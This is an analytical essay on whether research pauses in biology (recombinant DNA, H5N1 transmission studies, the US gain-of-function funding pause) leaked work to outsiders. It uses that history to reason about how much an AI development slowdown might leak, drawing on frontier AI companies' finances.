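# Why biology research pauses may have leaked less than an AI slowdown would

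## The pauses being compared and the argument about them

A research pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research. Scientists have called pauses on their own work, and governments have imposed them by withholding money, usually because a line of experiments looked dangerous and nobody had yet written rules for it. A common objection to pauses is that others may do the work instead. This shift is called *leakage*, and if enough work leaks, the pause considerably sets back the people who observe it while bringing the public little benefit.

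The best-known research pauses were in biology, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether they show that AI developers could slow down too. A sceptic can argue that an AI slowdown would leak more. On this view, little research moved elsewhere when biologists stopped because biology had small profits, public funding and few laboratories, whereas AI has large profits, private funding, mobile staff, software that people can copy and strong developers in rival states.

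### Three pauses in biology

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In the early 1970s biochemists learned to splice a gene from one organism into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium) and let the bacterium multiply it. They used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some of the biochemists feared that a laboratory strain with a tumour gene or a new resistance to antibiotics might spread. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories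 asked only for care in splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Most of the roughly 150 scientists there concluded that the work should go on under strict guidelines, though a few loudly disagreed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

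The next pause concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not pass from person to person. By late 2011, two research groups had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. In January 2012, the groups' lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to pause for 60 days any work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, then extended the pause to a year (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

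In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared the moratorium over in January 2013 for scientists whose governments had settled the conditions for such work. They told scientists in the United States, and US-funded scientists abroad, to wait for a decision from the US government. US officials published their funding rules on 21 February. For about four weeks, laboratories in some other countries were free to do experiments that American-funded ones were not.

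In genetics, *gain-of-function* covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The U.S. government (2014) used the term more narrowly when it announced the third pause, for research that improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease. That year federal laboratories had reported a series of accidents in which they shipped live anthrax in place of inactivated samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. On 17 October the government said it would release no new funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could still allow research they judged "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", as Epstein notes. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and the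 Department of Health and Human Services issued its framework in December 2017.

None of the three pauses was based on a statute. The first two relied on scientists keeping their word, and the third relied on the government's control of its own funding. All three had limits that matter for leakage. The 2014 pause, for instance, did not cover privately funded laboratories or foreign laboratories that took no American grants.

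### What an AI slowdown could mean

A *slowdown* is a deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development. A pause is one way to achieve it, and the other ways would leak differently.

A company builds a large AI model in a *training run*, which processes text, images and other data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and adjusts the model a little at each step. The run produces a very large file of numbers, the model's *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and use models. A *frontier developer* is a company or institute that can train models near the best in the world.

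The simplest slowdown is a stop to training runs above some size. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) likens that call to earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering. The comparison is fair up to a point, since both calls covered one class of work and left the rest alone. Under the AI pause, smaller training runs, research on algorithms and the sale of existing models could all have continued.

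An authority could instead limit compute by capping the chips a developer may buy or use. Developers would then decide for themselves which experiments to drop, so the cap's effect depends on what they would have done with the extra chips.

Developers could also restrict the use of AI in AI research. Frontier models now write much of the code and run some of the experiments at the companies that build them. A company that restricted this use would still do research, but more slowly, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it was keeping to the restriction.

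A company could also finish training a model and delay its release. It would then lose sales more than research, and a competitor may take its customers even though no research has moved elsewhere.

Who slows down matters as much as how. When one company stops some of its training, as happened in 2026, competitors that may be in the same city can continue theirs. A national rule would bind those competitors too, but not foreign developers or companies willing to move abroad. An agreement among the main AI powers would leave fewer developers unbound. A forecast about "an AI slowdown" means little unless the forecaster specifies the measure and who must follow it.

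### What counts as leakage

Leakage is work that outsiders do only because a pause stopped others from doing it. The *leakage rate* is the leaked work divided by all the work the pausing parties gave up, including any they resume after the pause.

Suppose a pause stops 100 experiments. The same laboratories do 70 of them after it ends, laboratories abroad do 10 because of the pause, and nobody ever does the other 20. During the same months, those foreign laboratories also do 30 experiments they had planned all along.

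| What happens | Experiments | Name | Counts as leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same laboratories do the work later | 70 | postponement | no |
| Nobody does the work | 20 | abandonment | no |
| Foreign laboratories do it because of the pause | 10 | leakage | yes |
| Foreign laboratories do work they would have done anyway | 30 | continuation | no, and it is not part of the 100 |

The rate follows from a subtraction and a division:

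leakage rate = (what outsiders did − what they would have done without the pause) ÷ what the pausing parties gave up = (40 − 30) ÷ 100 = 10%

Someone who counted only the foreign experiments done during the pause would put the leakage at 40%, four times the true figure. An observer who found the 70 experiments in print a few years later and concluded that the pause had achieved nothing would be mistaking a delay for a failure, when delay may have been the whole purpose. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues warned that their request would entail "postponement or possibly abandonment" of some worthwhile experiments.

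The figure of 30 is hard to establish because nobody can observe how many experiments foreign laboratories would have run without the pause. A historian has to infer it from their earlier plans and publications. The subtraction can also give a negative result. If the foreign laboratories depended on results or materials from the paused ones, they might manage only 25 experiments where they had planned 30, and the pause would then have slowed work abroad as well as at home.

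Josh Thorsteinson, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the pause of 1974–75 did not stop DNA splicing in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. That is a serious gap in the pause's coverage, but it is leakage only if Soviet scientists did more of this work because Western scientists had stopped. The Soviet government had its own reasons to pursue secret weapons research, so this may have been *continuation*, work that would have gone ahead without the pause, which is easy to mistake for leakage.

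A developer can also lose ground without any leakage. Suppose company A is twelve months ahead of company B and stops for six months, while B continues at its old pace. At the end, B is six months behind. B did nothing it wouldn't have done anyway, so the leakage rate is zero, but A has lost half its advantage. This is a *lost lead*, a rival's gain in relative position while the pausing party stands still. People who warn that a rival will catch up during a slowdown may mean either leakage or a lost lead. Leakage defeats the aim of reducing the total amount of dangerous work. A lost lead can occur even when a pause reduces that total as intended, and the objection to it is about who ends up ahead.

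Counting experiments treats them all as equal. This is a rough approximation in biology and a worse one in AI, where one large training run can use more compute than thousands of small ones. A leakage rate for AI would need another unit, such as compute, spending or progress on a measure of ability, and these can give different rates. If a company cancels a large run and three of its engineers take the central idea to a competitor, leakage would be very small measured in compute but could be large measured in progress.

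### The argument in steps

With these terms the sceptic's case comes to six premises and a conclusion.

1. Little of the work that biologists gave up in the three pauses moved elsewhere.
2. Biologists lost little money by stopping, and outsiders stood to earn little by stepping in. A frontier developer that stops gives up large revenues, which a competitor can collect.
3. Public agencies paid for most of the biology and so held a *lever*, meaning something that an authority can withhold to make a pause hold. Private capital pays for most frontier AI.
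4. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most were in the United States or in countries friendly to it. AI has strong developers in both the United States and China, whose governments are rivals.
5. The biology was hard to move. It took special facilities and *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by practice and contact and that written instructions do not fully convey. AI researchers change employers easily, and whoever obtains code or weights can copy them.
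6. The conditions in premises 2 to 5 kept leakage low in biology, and without them it would rise.

Therefore a larger share of the work given up in an AI slowdown would leak.

Several people have made parts of this case, often about something other than AI. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asked what the events of 1974–75 could teach people who worry about AI. She quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus "would be far harder to achieve today", because the scientific community had grown and commercial pressure had intensified competition. That loosely supports premises 2 and 4. But the quoted passage does not mention AI, and it concerns whether scientists could agree to hold back, not how much work would move once they had agreed. The two questions are connected because those who refuse to join could take over the work.

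Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 moratorium, told an interviewer quoted by Grace that Congress's idea of prohibiting recombinant DNA research disappeared because the biotechnology company Genentech was founded and first sold stock. He has also written that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for publicly funded scientists to settle with the public how to regulate it. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the Asilomar approach would work on newer controversies, such as those over stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops, partly because economic self-interest so often entered into them. These remarks suggest that profit makes a pause harder to start and harder to keep politically, but they leave open whether it makes the work move elsewhere.

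The best-known figure for premise 3 comes from David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar. He told Grace that NIH supplied more than 90% of research money at the time, and that two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, followed its lead. This gave NIH strong leverage, which it used to enforce the 1976 guidelines. But Grace points out that nobody enforced the moratorium itself, and scientists observed it anyway. Premise 3 may therefore explain little about the earliest and most famous of the three pauses.

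Thorsteinson comes closest to the whole argument. He contrasts a small molecular biology community, mostly in the United States, with a massive and dispersed AI research community, and he thinks the incentives to build transformative AI are far greater than any that recombinant DNA offered. He adds that the biologists stopped for a few months and expected to resume, whereas a useful AI pause would have to last much longer, probably with no fixed end. This matters for leakage because researchers have little reason to move if they expect to resume within months, and more if the stop is indefinite. He also notes that AI developers ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 request for a pause. That is evidence against voluntary pauses, which are his subject, but not evidence about leakage, since no work stopped.

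Vermeer compares AI with four older technologies, and his comparison supports only half of what the sceptic needs for premise 5. He says the end products of AI development are digital (weights, code and user interfaces), and that governments find such assets far harder to control than physical ones. His example is American export controls on encryption software, which did not stop determined users abroad from getting strong encryption. There is also some evidence that American firms lost business to foreign competitors free of such rules. But he also says that AI, like nuclear technology, requires a very high level of technology and expertise, and he lists genetic engineering among the technologies with no high barrier to entry. If he is right about the barriers, an outsider in 1974 could have taken up a paused experiment more easily than an outsider today could take up a paused frontier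 training run, which counts against the sceptic's argument.

The sceptic must also assume that rivals can do the leader's work without the leader, which is not among the six premises. Much of a follower's progress may come from the leader's ideas, outputs, staff or products. This is *diffusion*, which some writers call drafting. One form is *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If followers rely heavily on diffusion, a leader that slows down gives them less to build on. They could then slow down too, like the foreign laboratories that managed 25 experiments instead of 30.

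Even if we accept every premise, the conclusion compares a historical record with a forecast. Premise 1 is a historical claim that researchers can check, imperfectly, against publications, grants and participants' memories. No such record exists for a broad AI slowdown, so the claim about it is a prediction of how companies and governments would behave under a measure that nobody has yet specified.

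The record is also thin, with only three cases, all in the life sciences and all begun largely by Americans or with American money. By the sceptic's own account, all three had the four favourable conditions, so they cannot show which condition mattered or whether a pause would hold without one or two of them. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because scientists agree to pause most easily when the field is small and they would give up little by stopping. People seldom stop when they would give up a lot, so there is little evidence of where the work would have gone if they had.

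## How much paused biology work moved elsewhere

Measuring the leakage from a biology pause would require a list of the experiments that laboratories stopped and a list of the experiments that other laboratories began as a result. Nobody appears to have compiled the second list for any of the three pauses. The evidence that little work moved consists mostly of participants' accounts and the absence of reported cases, and it is better for some pauses than for others.

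### The moratorium of 1974–75

The usual evidence that scientists observed the recombinant DNA moratorium is one claim, which two organisers made about twenty years after the event and other sources have repeated. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium "was universally observed", despite widespread consternation among scientists, but they cited nothing in support. Paul Berg had led the committee that asked for the moratorium, and the molecular biologist Maxine Singer had helped to organise the Asilomar conference that ended it. Berg used the same sentence again in 2004. The National Library of Medicine repeats the phrase in its history of the period, and Grace, who also writes that everyone kept to the moratorium, relies on Berg's 2004 article.

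Berg and Singer may well have been right, since the field was small and its leading members met often. But nobody inspected laboratories in 1974, and two Americans could not have known what every laboratory in the world was doing. Accounts from the time by people who stood to lose by stopping their work would be better evidence.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA: The End of the Beginning* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the director of NIH from 1975 to 1981, describes a memorandum that the geneticist Roy Curtiss sent in August 1974 to the scientists who had asked for the pause. He copied it to hundreds of molecular biologists. Curtiss disagreed with the scope of the request, but he pledged to stop building new kinds of bacterial plasmid, which he was then doing, and not to start any work with DNA from animal viruses. Scientists in France had less choice, because a government research agency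 imposed a similar moratorium that summer through its grant reviews. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the leading work there, set up a working party to decide how to respond. Britain and France had some of the strongest laboratories outside the United States, so they were likely places for the paused work to go.

Fredrickson also describes bitter arguments at Asilomar. James Watson, who had signed the original letter, demanded an end to the moratorium, and four or five people voted against the final statement. Yet Fredrickson's account mentions no accusation that anyone had broken the moratorium. This is an argument from silence, but many of the scientists there were competitors, and any who thought rivals were getting ahead by cheating would have had good reason to complain.

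According to Fredrickson's footnotes, NIH scientists in the early 1970s shared samples of certain hybrid viruses only with outside researchers who signed a memorandum about precautions, and a number of those researchers did not follow it. If some scientists broke a signed agreement with NIH, others may have ignored a request from their colleagues that they had never signed. Ignoring it openly would have gained them little, because molecular biologists earn credit by publishing first and an early paper would have exposed them. But a laboratory could have started in secret and published after February 1975, and nobody has a good way to find such cases now.

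The request was also easier to obey because it was narrow. Biologists had recently put toad DNA into bacteria and were preparing to do the same with fruit-fly DNA. The letter asked them only to weigh such experiments carefully. A scientist who had to put off one project could switch to a related one in the same lab, which is much easier than moving abroad.

Watson waited out the restrictions and then did the work himself. In an interview that Grace quotes, he recalled being depressed because he could not tell whether he faced "a six-month delay" or several years. His laboratory waited about two years before it could do what it wanted, and then, he said, "it was wonderful". The delay outlasted the moratorium because the Asilomar rules required high-containment laboratories for some experiments, and few such laboratories existed.

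Berg had already held back on his own in 1971, when he put off a plan to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. The postponement became indefinite after one of his co-workers left the following spring. Meanwhile, Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco continued a related line of work, and by the summer of 1973 they had put a plasmid carrying resistance genes into *E. coli*. Nothing suggests that they did so because Berg had stopped, so this was continuation. Still, the field held back only when a group of its leaders asked everyone to stop together.

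### The bird flu pause of 2012–13

The H5N1 pause is easier to assess because the 39 people who agreed to it signed their names. MDedge, a medical news site, listed their countries as the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan, China, Canada, Germany and Italy. *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) lists among its signatories the heads of both groups that had made the virus spread between ferrets, along with leading influenza researchers in Hong Kong and the Chinese city of Harbin. Taking over the experiments would have required live H5N1, a high-containment animal laboratory and experience with both, and many of the people who had all three had signed.

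The signatories agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible, and also promised not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Without this second promise, which Epstein quotes, the two groups could have kept studying the viruses they had made.

The researchers who signed the pause on H5N1 transmission research planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for 369, from 20 January 2012 to 23 January 2013. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* puts the pause at "more than 8 months", about the time that had passed when three leading signatories published a call to end it. That call, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, is some evidence of compliance. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the two groups with the most to gain from restarting, and in October they were still asking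 their peers for permission.

The pause was voluntary, but the scientists may have stopped partly to avoid being stopped by a government. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* that Fouchier acknowledged that he and the others who began the letter were worried about this. NIH had also sponsored both of the ferret studies.

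The United States, the largest funder of influenza research, had not yet settled its rules when the pause ended, the Los Angeles Times noted in *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, depended on American money and had to wait. Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands also received American money, but he told a reporter that he had other funds and would probably restart within weeks. "It certainly will not take months," he said in a story carried by WFDD, a public radio station in North Carolina.

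Fouchier's work was postponed rather than moved, since he was returning to his own experiments. Work would have leaked if he, or someone else abroad, had done Kawaoka's experiments because Kawaoka could not. The four-week gap before the American rules came out was too short for anyone to take over a project of this kind. Fouchier's remark about restarting also suggests that he had stopped, though this is his own account.

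Governments disagreed about safety as well as timing. The Dutch advisory commission on genetic modification thought an enhanced version of containment level 3, out of four levels, was enough for these experiments. Canada's public health agency wanted level 4, the strictest, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people. Such a difference gives researchers a reason to move experiments to the country with looser requirements, and unlike a pause, it can last for years.

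### The funding pause of 2014–17

The American funding pause ought to be the best test of the three. It lasted three years and two months, it had no fixed end, and researchers abroad could carry on if they took no American grants. By NIH's count, it initially stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten, leaving eleven on hold.

We lack evidence about what happened to those eleven projects. Their leaders could have waited, dropped the question, redesigned the experiments so that the pause no longer covered them, or found money or partners elsewhere. Only the last would be leakage. With so few projects, one or two cases would change the result a lot. If one had moved abroad, the leakage rate would have been about 9%, counting projects equally. A researcher could trace the staff, later grants and publications of all eleven with modest effort. Until someone does, there is no more support for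 the claim that the pause leaked little than for the opposite claim.

The exemptions also make the case harder to interpret. Scientists with a fair chance of getting permission to continue at home have less reason to leave, so low leakage would partly reflect how often NIH granted exemptions.

### Three harder cases

People who doubt that biologists can hold back usually cite other episodes. Some of these are breaches, in which people broke an agreement or rule that already bound them. A breach can do great harm, but it is leakage only if the work moved because someone else had stopped.

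According to the historian Matthew Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme when the Asilomar conference met, and members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. Five Soviet scientists attended. Their spokesman, A. A. Bayev, said they agreed with the consensus, and Fredrickson left with the impression that Soviet molecular biology was lagging. The programme went on for years after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and its scientists used recombinant DNA to engineer more dangerous microbes. If some of them were already splicing DNA during the moratorium, as Thorsteinson believes, then the moratorium can have been "universally observed" only in open science. But the programme began before Berg's committee published its letter, which supports treating it as work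 that continued rather than work that moved. It also breached the treaty. The letter may have alerted weapons planners to which experiments were dangerous, but a letter that gave the same warning without any moratorium could have done so too.

American money helped pay for the disputed coronavirus research in Wuhan. In June 2014, four months before the funding pause, NIH began a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists there attached the spike proteins of newly found bat viruses to a related bat virus and tested the hybrids in mice with a human receptor. Critics say this was the kind of research the government had stopped funding. NIH and EcoHealth say it was not, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. Letters since made public show that NIH officials raised the question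 in 2016, accepted EcoHealth's answer, and told it to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice given one hybrid had become sicker than mice given the original virus, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. The work was either a breach of the pause or a continuation of research the pause didn't cover. It was not leakage on either account, because the grant was older than the pause and the letters do not show an American project moving to Wuhan after losing its money. Whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory is a separate dispute. Cobb thinks the claim that gain-of-function research caused it is mistaken.

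In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. No formal moratorium was in force, but the organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also forbade it, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He Jiankui broke the rules, but he does not seem to have taken over an experiment that a foreign clinic had given up, and Cobb notes that most countries still ban the practice. The case does show that a low leakage rate does not always mean that restraint has worked. Almost every scientist in the field held back, so the rate was close to zero, but one man's decision was still enough to produce the outcome that the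 others wanted to prevent.

### A ban that stopped at the city line

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted recombinant DNA experiments that needed the higher levels of containment. The ban lasted about seven months. After a review by a board of mostly non-scientists, the council allowed the work under a city ordinance. The ban did not apply in Boston, just across the river.

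Boston was just across the river from Cambridge, but a scientist who moved there still needed a university or hospital to take him in and a suitable containment laboratory, which few places had. Distance was therefore probably not the main obstacle to leakage. Tom Maniatis, a young molecular biologist at Harvard, did leave, taking his gene-cloning work to Cold Spring Harbor in New York and later to the California Institute of Technology. By most accounts, he left partly because of the dispute in Cambridge. To the extent that the ban caused his move, it counts as leakage. How many others moved, or sent single experiments across the river, is unknown.

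The biotechnology industry grew out of this research, and the Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules made commercial biotechnology possible there rather than hindering it. This is good evidence against a lasting move away from regulation, but it does not show what laboratories did during the seven months when Cambridge halted the higher-containment experiments.

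A more recent example of restraint concerns *mirror bacteria*. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and people, animals and plants might have no defence against it. In December 2024 dozens of leading researchers, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, argued that nobody should make one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. The following February about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there, and later published 27 statements, some on mirror life and synthetic cells. Each statement needed the support of only about 30 people, Cobb reports, and none is binding.

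In 2024, the researchers who warned against making mirror bacteria thought one was at least ten years away. Scientists who hold back in 2026 are therefore giving up a distant goal, and an outsider who took it up could not reach it soon either. The restraint will be tested if the remaining steps become cheap while it is still voluntary.

### Why researchers wait out a short pause

Leakage may have been low because the two pauses with the best evidence were short, or at least the researchers expected them to be. This explanation is simpler than the sceptic's argument, which relies on small profits, public funding and the small number of laboratories.

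A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a laboratory expects a pause to last *T* months. Moving the experiment costs *C*, and the new site needs *s* months before it is ready. Each month of delay costs the laboratory *v* in lost progress, prestige or income. Moving saves *T − s* months of delay, so it is worthwhile only if

*v* × (*T − s*) > *C*, or in other words *T* > *s* + *C*/*v*.

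In an invented example, a laboratory needs six months to set up elsewhere, moving costs $300,000, and each month of delay costs $50,000. The move costs as much as six months of delay, so adding the six months of setup gives a threshold of 12 months. The laboratory would wait out a seven-month pause but move during a three-year one. If delay cost ten times as much, the threshold would fall to 6.6 months. Even higher delay costs could not bring it below the time needed to set up elsewhere.

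The same reasoning applies to an outsider considering taking over the work. The outsider must spend *s* months preparing and then has only the rest of the pause before the original team returns with its materials, trained staff and earlier results. Fouchier expected to be running again within weeks, so a newcomer would have had a very short head start.

Whether researchers move their work during a pause depends on how much longer they expect it to last. Berg's committee asked in July 1974 for a conference early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when a decision would come. The H5N1 researchers first agreed to pause for 60 days. Their pause lasted six times that long, but by October its leaders were saying publicly that it should end, and a colleague who believed them had little reason to move. A year-long pause may cause less leakage if researchers expect it to end at any moment than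 if its length is announced in advance.

The expected length of a pause does not fully explain who leaves. Maniatis left Cambridge even though the council's ban was initially meant to last only a few months. He was early in his career, when losing a year does more harm, and he may have doubted that the council would let the work resume. People in the same pause can face different values of *v* and expect different values of *T*, so some will leave while most stay.

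This explanation has different implications from the sceptic's. If leakage was low because the pauses were short, a long pause in biology should have leaked noticeably, and a brief AI pause with a credible end date might leak little despite the profits. If biology's small profits and few laboratories kept leakage low, a long biology pause should have leaked little too. The funding pause of 2014–17 was long enough to help decide between the two explanations, so the missing history of its eleven projects matters more than their number suggests.

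### How strong the evidence is

The sceptic's first premise is that little of the paused work moved elsewhere, which is reasonable for the first two pauses and unproven for the third. Below, "well supported" means records from the time support the claim, "plausible" means the claim fits the evidence but depends largely on participants' word or on the lack of contrary reports, and "unknown" means the evidence does not favour either answer.

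| Case | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists in open laboratories kept to the moratorium | plausible |
| | Little of the paused work moved elsewhere | plausible |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | The 39 signatories stopped until the pause ended | well supported |
| | Nobody else took over their experiments | plausible |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Little of the paused work moved elsewhere | unknown |
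| Soviet weapons programme | It was continuation, not leakage | plausible |
| Coronavirus work in Wuhan | The American pause moved work there | unknown; the grant's date counts against it |
| Genome-edited children, 2018 | It was a breach, not leakage | well supported |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | The ban drove some work out of the city | plausible; the amount is unknown |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Restraint will hold without leakage | unknown |

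## The money lost by stopping

Short pauses may explain why most biologists waited instead of moving. The sceptic says they waited because they had little money at stake. If the sceptic is right, more work should have moved in the parts of biology where people could get rich.

### When it pays to carry on

The premise is easier to test as a condition. A laboratory or company carries on when the gain it expects from being first exceeds the penalty it expects plus the standing it expects to lose:

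(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *F* + *S*

*V* is the value of being first. The party's chance of being first is *p*₁ if it carries on and *p*₀ if it stops. *F* is the expected penalty, which is the size of a penalty, such as a fine or a lost grant, multiplied by the chance of incurring it. *S* is the expected loss of standing with colleagues, customers or governments.

What a party loses by stopping depends on both the size of the prize and how much stopping lowers its chance of winning. A party that stops alone may be left with almost no chance, but one that stops along with all its competitors loses little, because its chance of winning later hardly falls. Stopping together is difficult, though, because anyone who carries on in secret while the others wait is very likely to win.

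The condition describes someone whom the pause binds. An outsider has promised nothing, so *F* and *S* are small for it, and mainly the cost of the work holds it back. Suppose it must spend $30 million to compete for a $100 million prize. While the leader is working, the outsider has a 20% chance of winning, worth $20 million, so it stays out. When the leader pauses, the chance rises to 50%, worth $50 million, and the pause leaks because the outsider now enters.

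If the prize is $1 billion, a 20% chance of winning it is worth $200 million, so the outsider started work long before anyone talked of pausing. The pause does not change its decision, so its work counts as continuation.

These numbers are invented, but they show a weakness in the sceptic's premise. A bigger prize attracts more outsiders and attracts them earlier. Large profits are therefore good evidence that rivals will be busy during an AI slowdown, but much weaker evidence that the slowdown will make them busier. The sceptic needs another step to get from profit to leakage. For example, a rival might win the paused company's customers and spend the proceeds on more research, or investors might move their money to the rival. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the size of the profits alone.

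### A biologist in 1974 and a company in 2026

A biologist who was first to make a new kind of spliced DNA in 1974 could expect credit, a better post and perhaps a Nobel Prize, but little revenue. Scientific credit is also less all-or-nothing than it seems. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard molecular biologist who later raced to make insulin, told the student newspaper that a contribution to knowledge is broad enough that missing the first day doesn't mean losing. Gil's *A Scientific Race* also quotes him as saying, "I like to rush."

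The moratorium carried no formal penalty, so *F* was close to zero. Scientists were deterred mainly by the risk to their professional standing. A rule-breaker would have offended the people who reviewed papers and grant applications, and publishing an early result would have revealed the breach. A company can profit from a model without telling anyone when or how it trained it, and this difference may matter as much as the amount of money.

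Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed public accounts of any AI company. It published a prospectus in October 2026 before offering its shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. A month later the company put its *run rate*, a short period's sales scaled up to a full year, at about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

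Figures for its main competitor, OpenAI, are less certain. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* put OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion in September. The table's figure for the money investors have put into Anthropic comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

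| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | company-stated, in The Standard |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | company-stated, in NDTV Profit |
| Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 | $190–200 billion | reported by PYMNTS |
| OpenAI's run rate, autumn 2026 | about $50 billion or $70 billion | reported; the accounts differ |
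| Money Anthropic has raised | $141 billion | from the prospectus, as read by Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's commitments to pay for compute | $895 billion | company-stated, in The Standard |
| Value Anthropic sought in its share offering | about $1 trillion | reported by NDTV Profit |

The investment figures are better evidence of motive than the revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so stopping would mean giving up the prospect of large profits more than profits it already makes. Investors have paid for that prospect, and the company has signed contracts that only make sense if those large profits arrive.

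Those contracts add a cost that no biologist faced in 1974. James Watson's laboratory lost about two years to the DNA restrictions, but it owed no payments of this kind. About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The company agreed to pay one supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It told investors that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default (as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

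A pause in training would not waste all of that spending, because companies could often use the same chips to serve paying customers. The pause would be most expensive for a company that had rented more chips than its existing products could use.

### The patent that Stanford filed during the moratorium

Some money was at stake in biology in 1974. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had a working method for splicing genes. With John Morrow, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory, they had used it to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*. A few weeks before Berg and his colleagues published their call for a moratorium, the *New York Times* reported the frog experiment and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin.

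Niels Reimers, who managed patents and licences at Stanford, read the article and contacted the scientists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what happened next. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen also hesitated, until Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the proceeds of their research to private industry. In July 1974 Cohen and Boyer signed the moratorium letter. In November, shortly before the filing deadline, Stanford applied for a patent on their method.

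The moratorium covered only experiments, so the patent application did not break it, but it embarrassed the people who had asked others to stop. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign statements that they were not inventors, and Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that NIH had largely paid for. Two weeks before the Asilomar conference, Reimers told a Stanford administrator about the worry that the university was seeking a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". The people discussing it in Berg's office considered handing the invention to an outside body or dropping the application, but Stanford went ahead. Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks, according to Yi, citing the historian Matthew Cobb.

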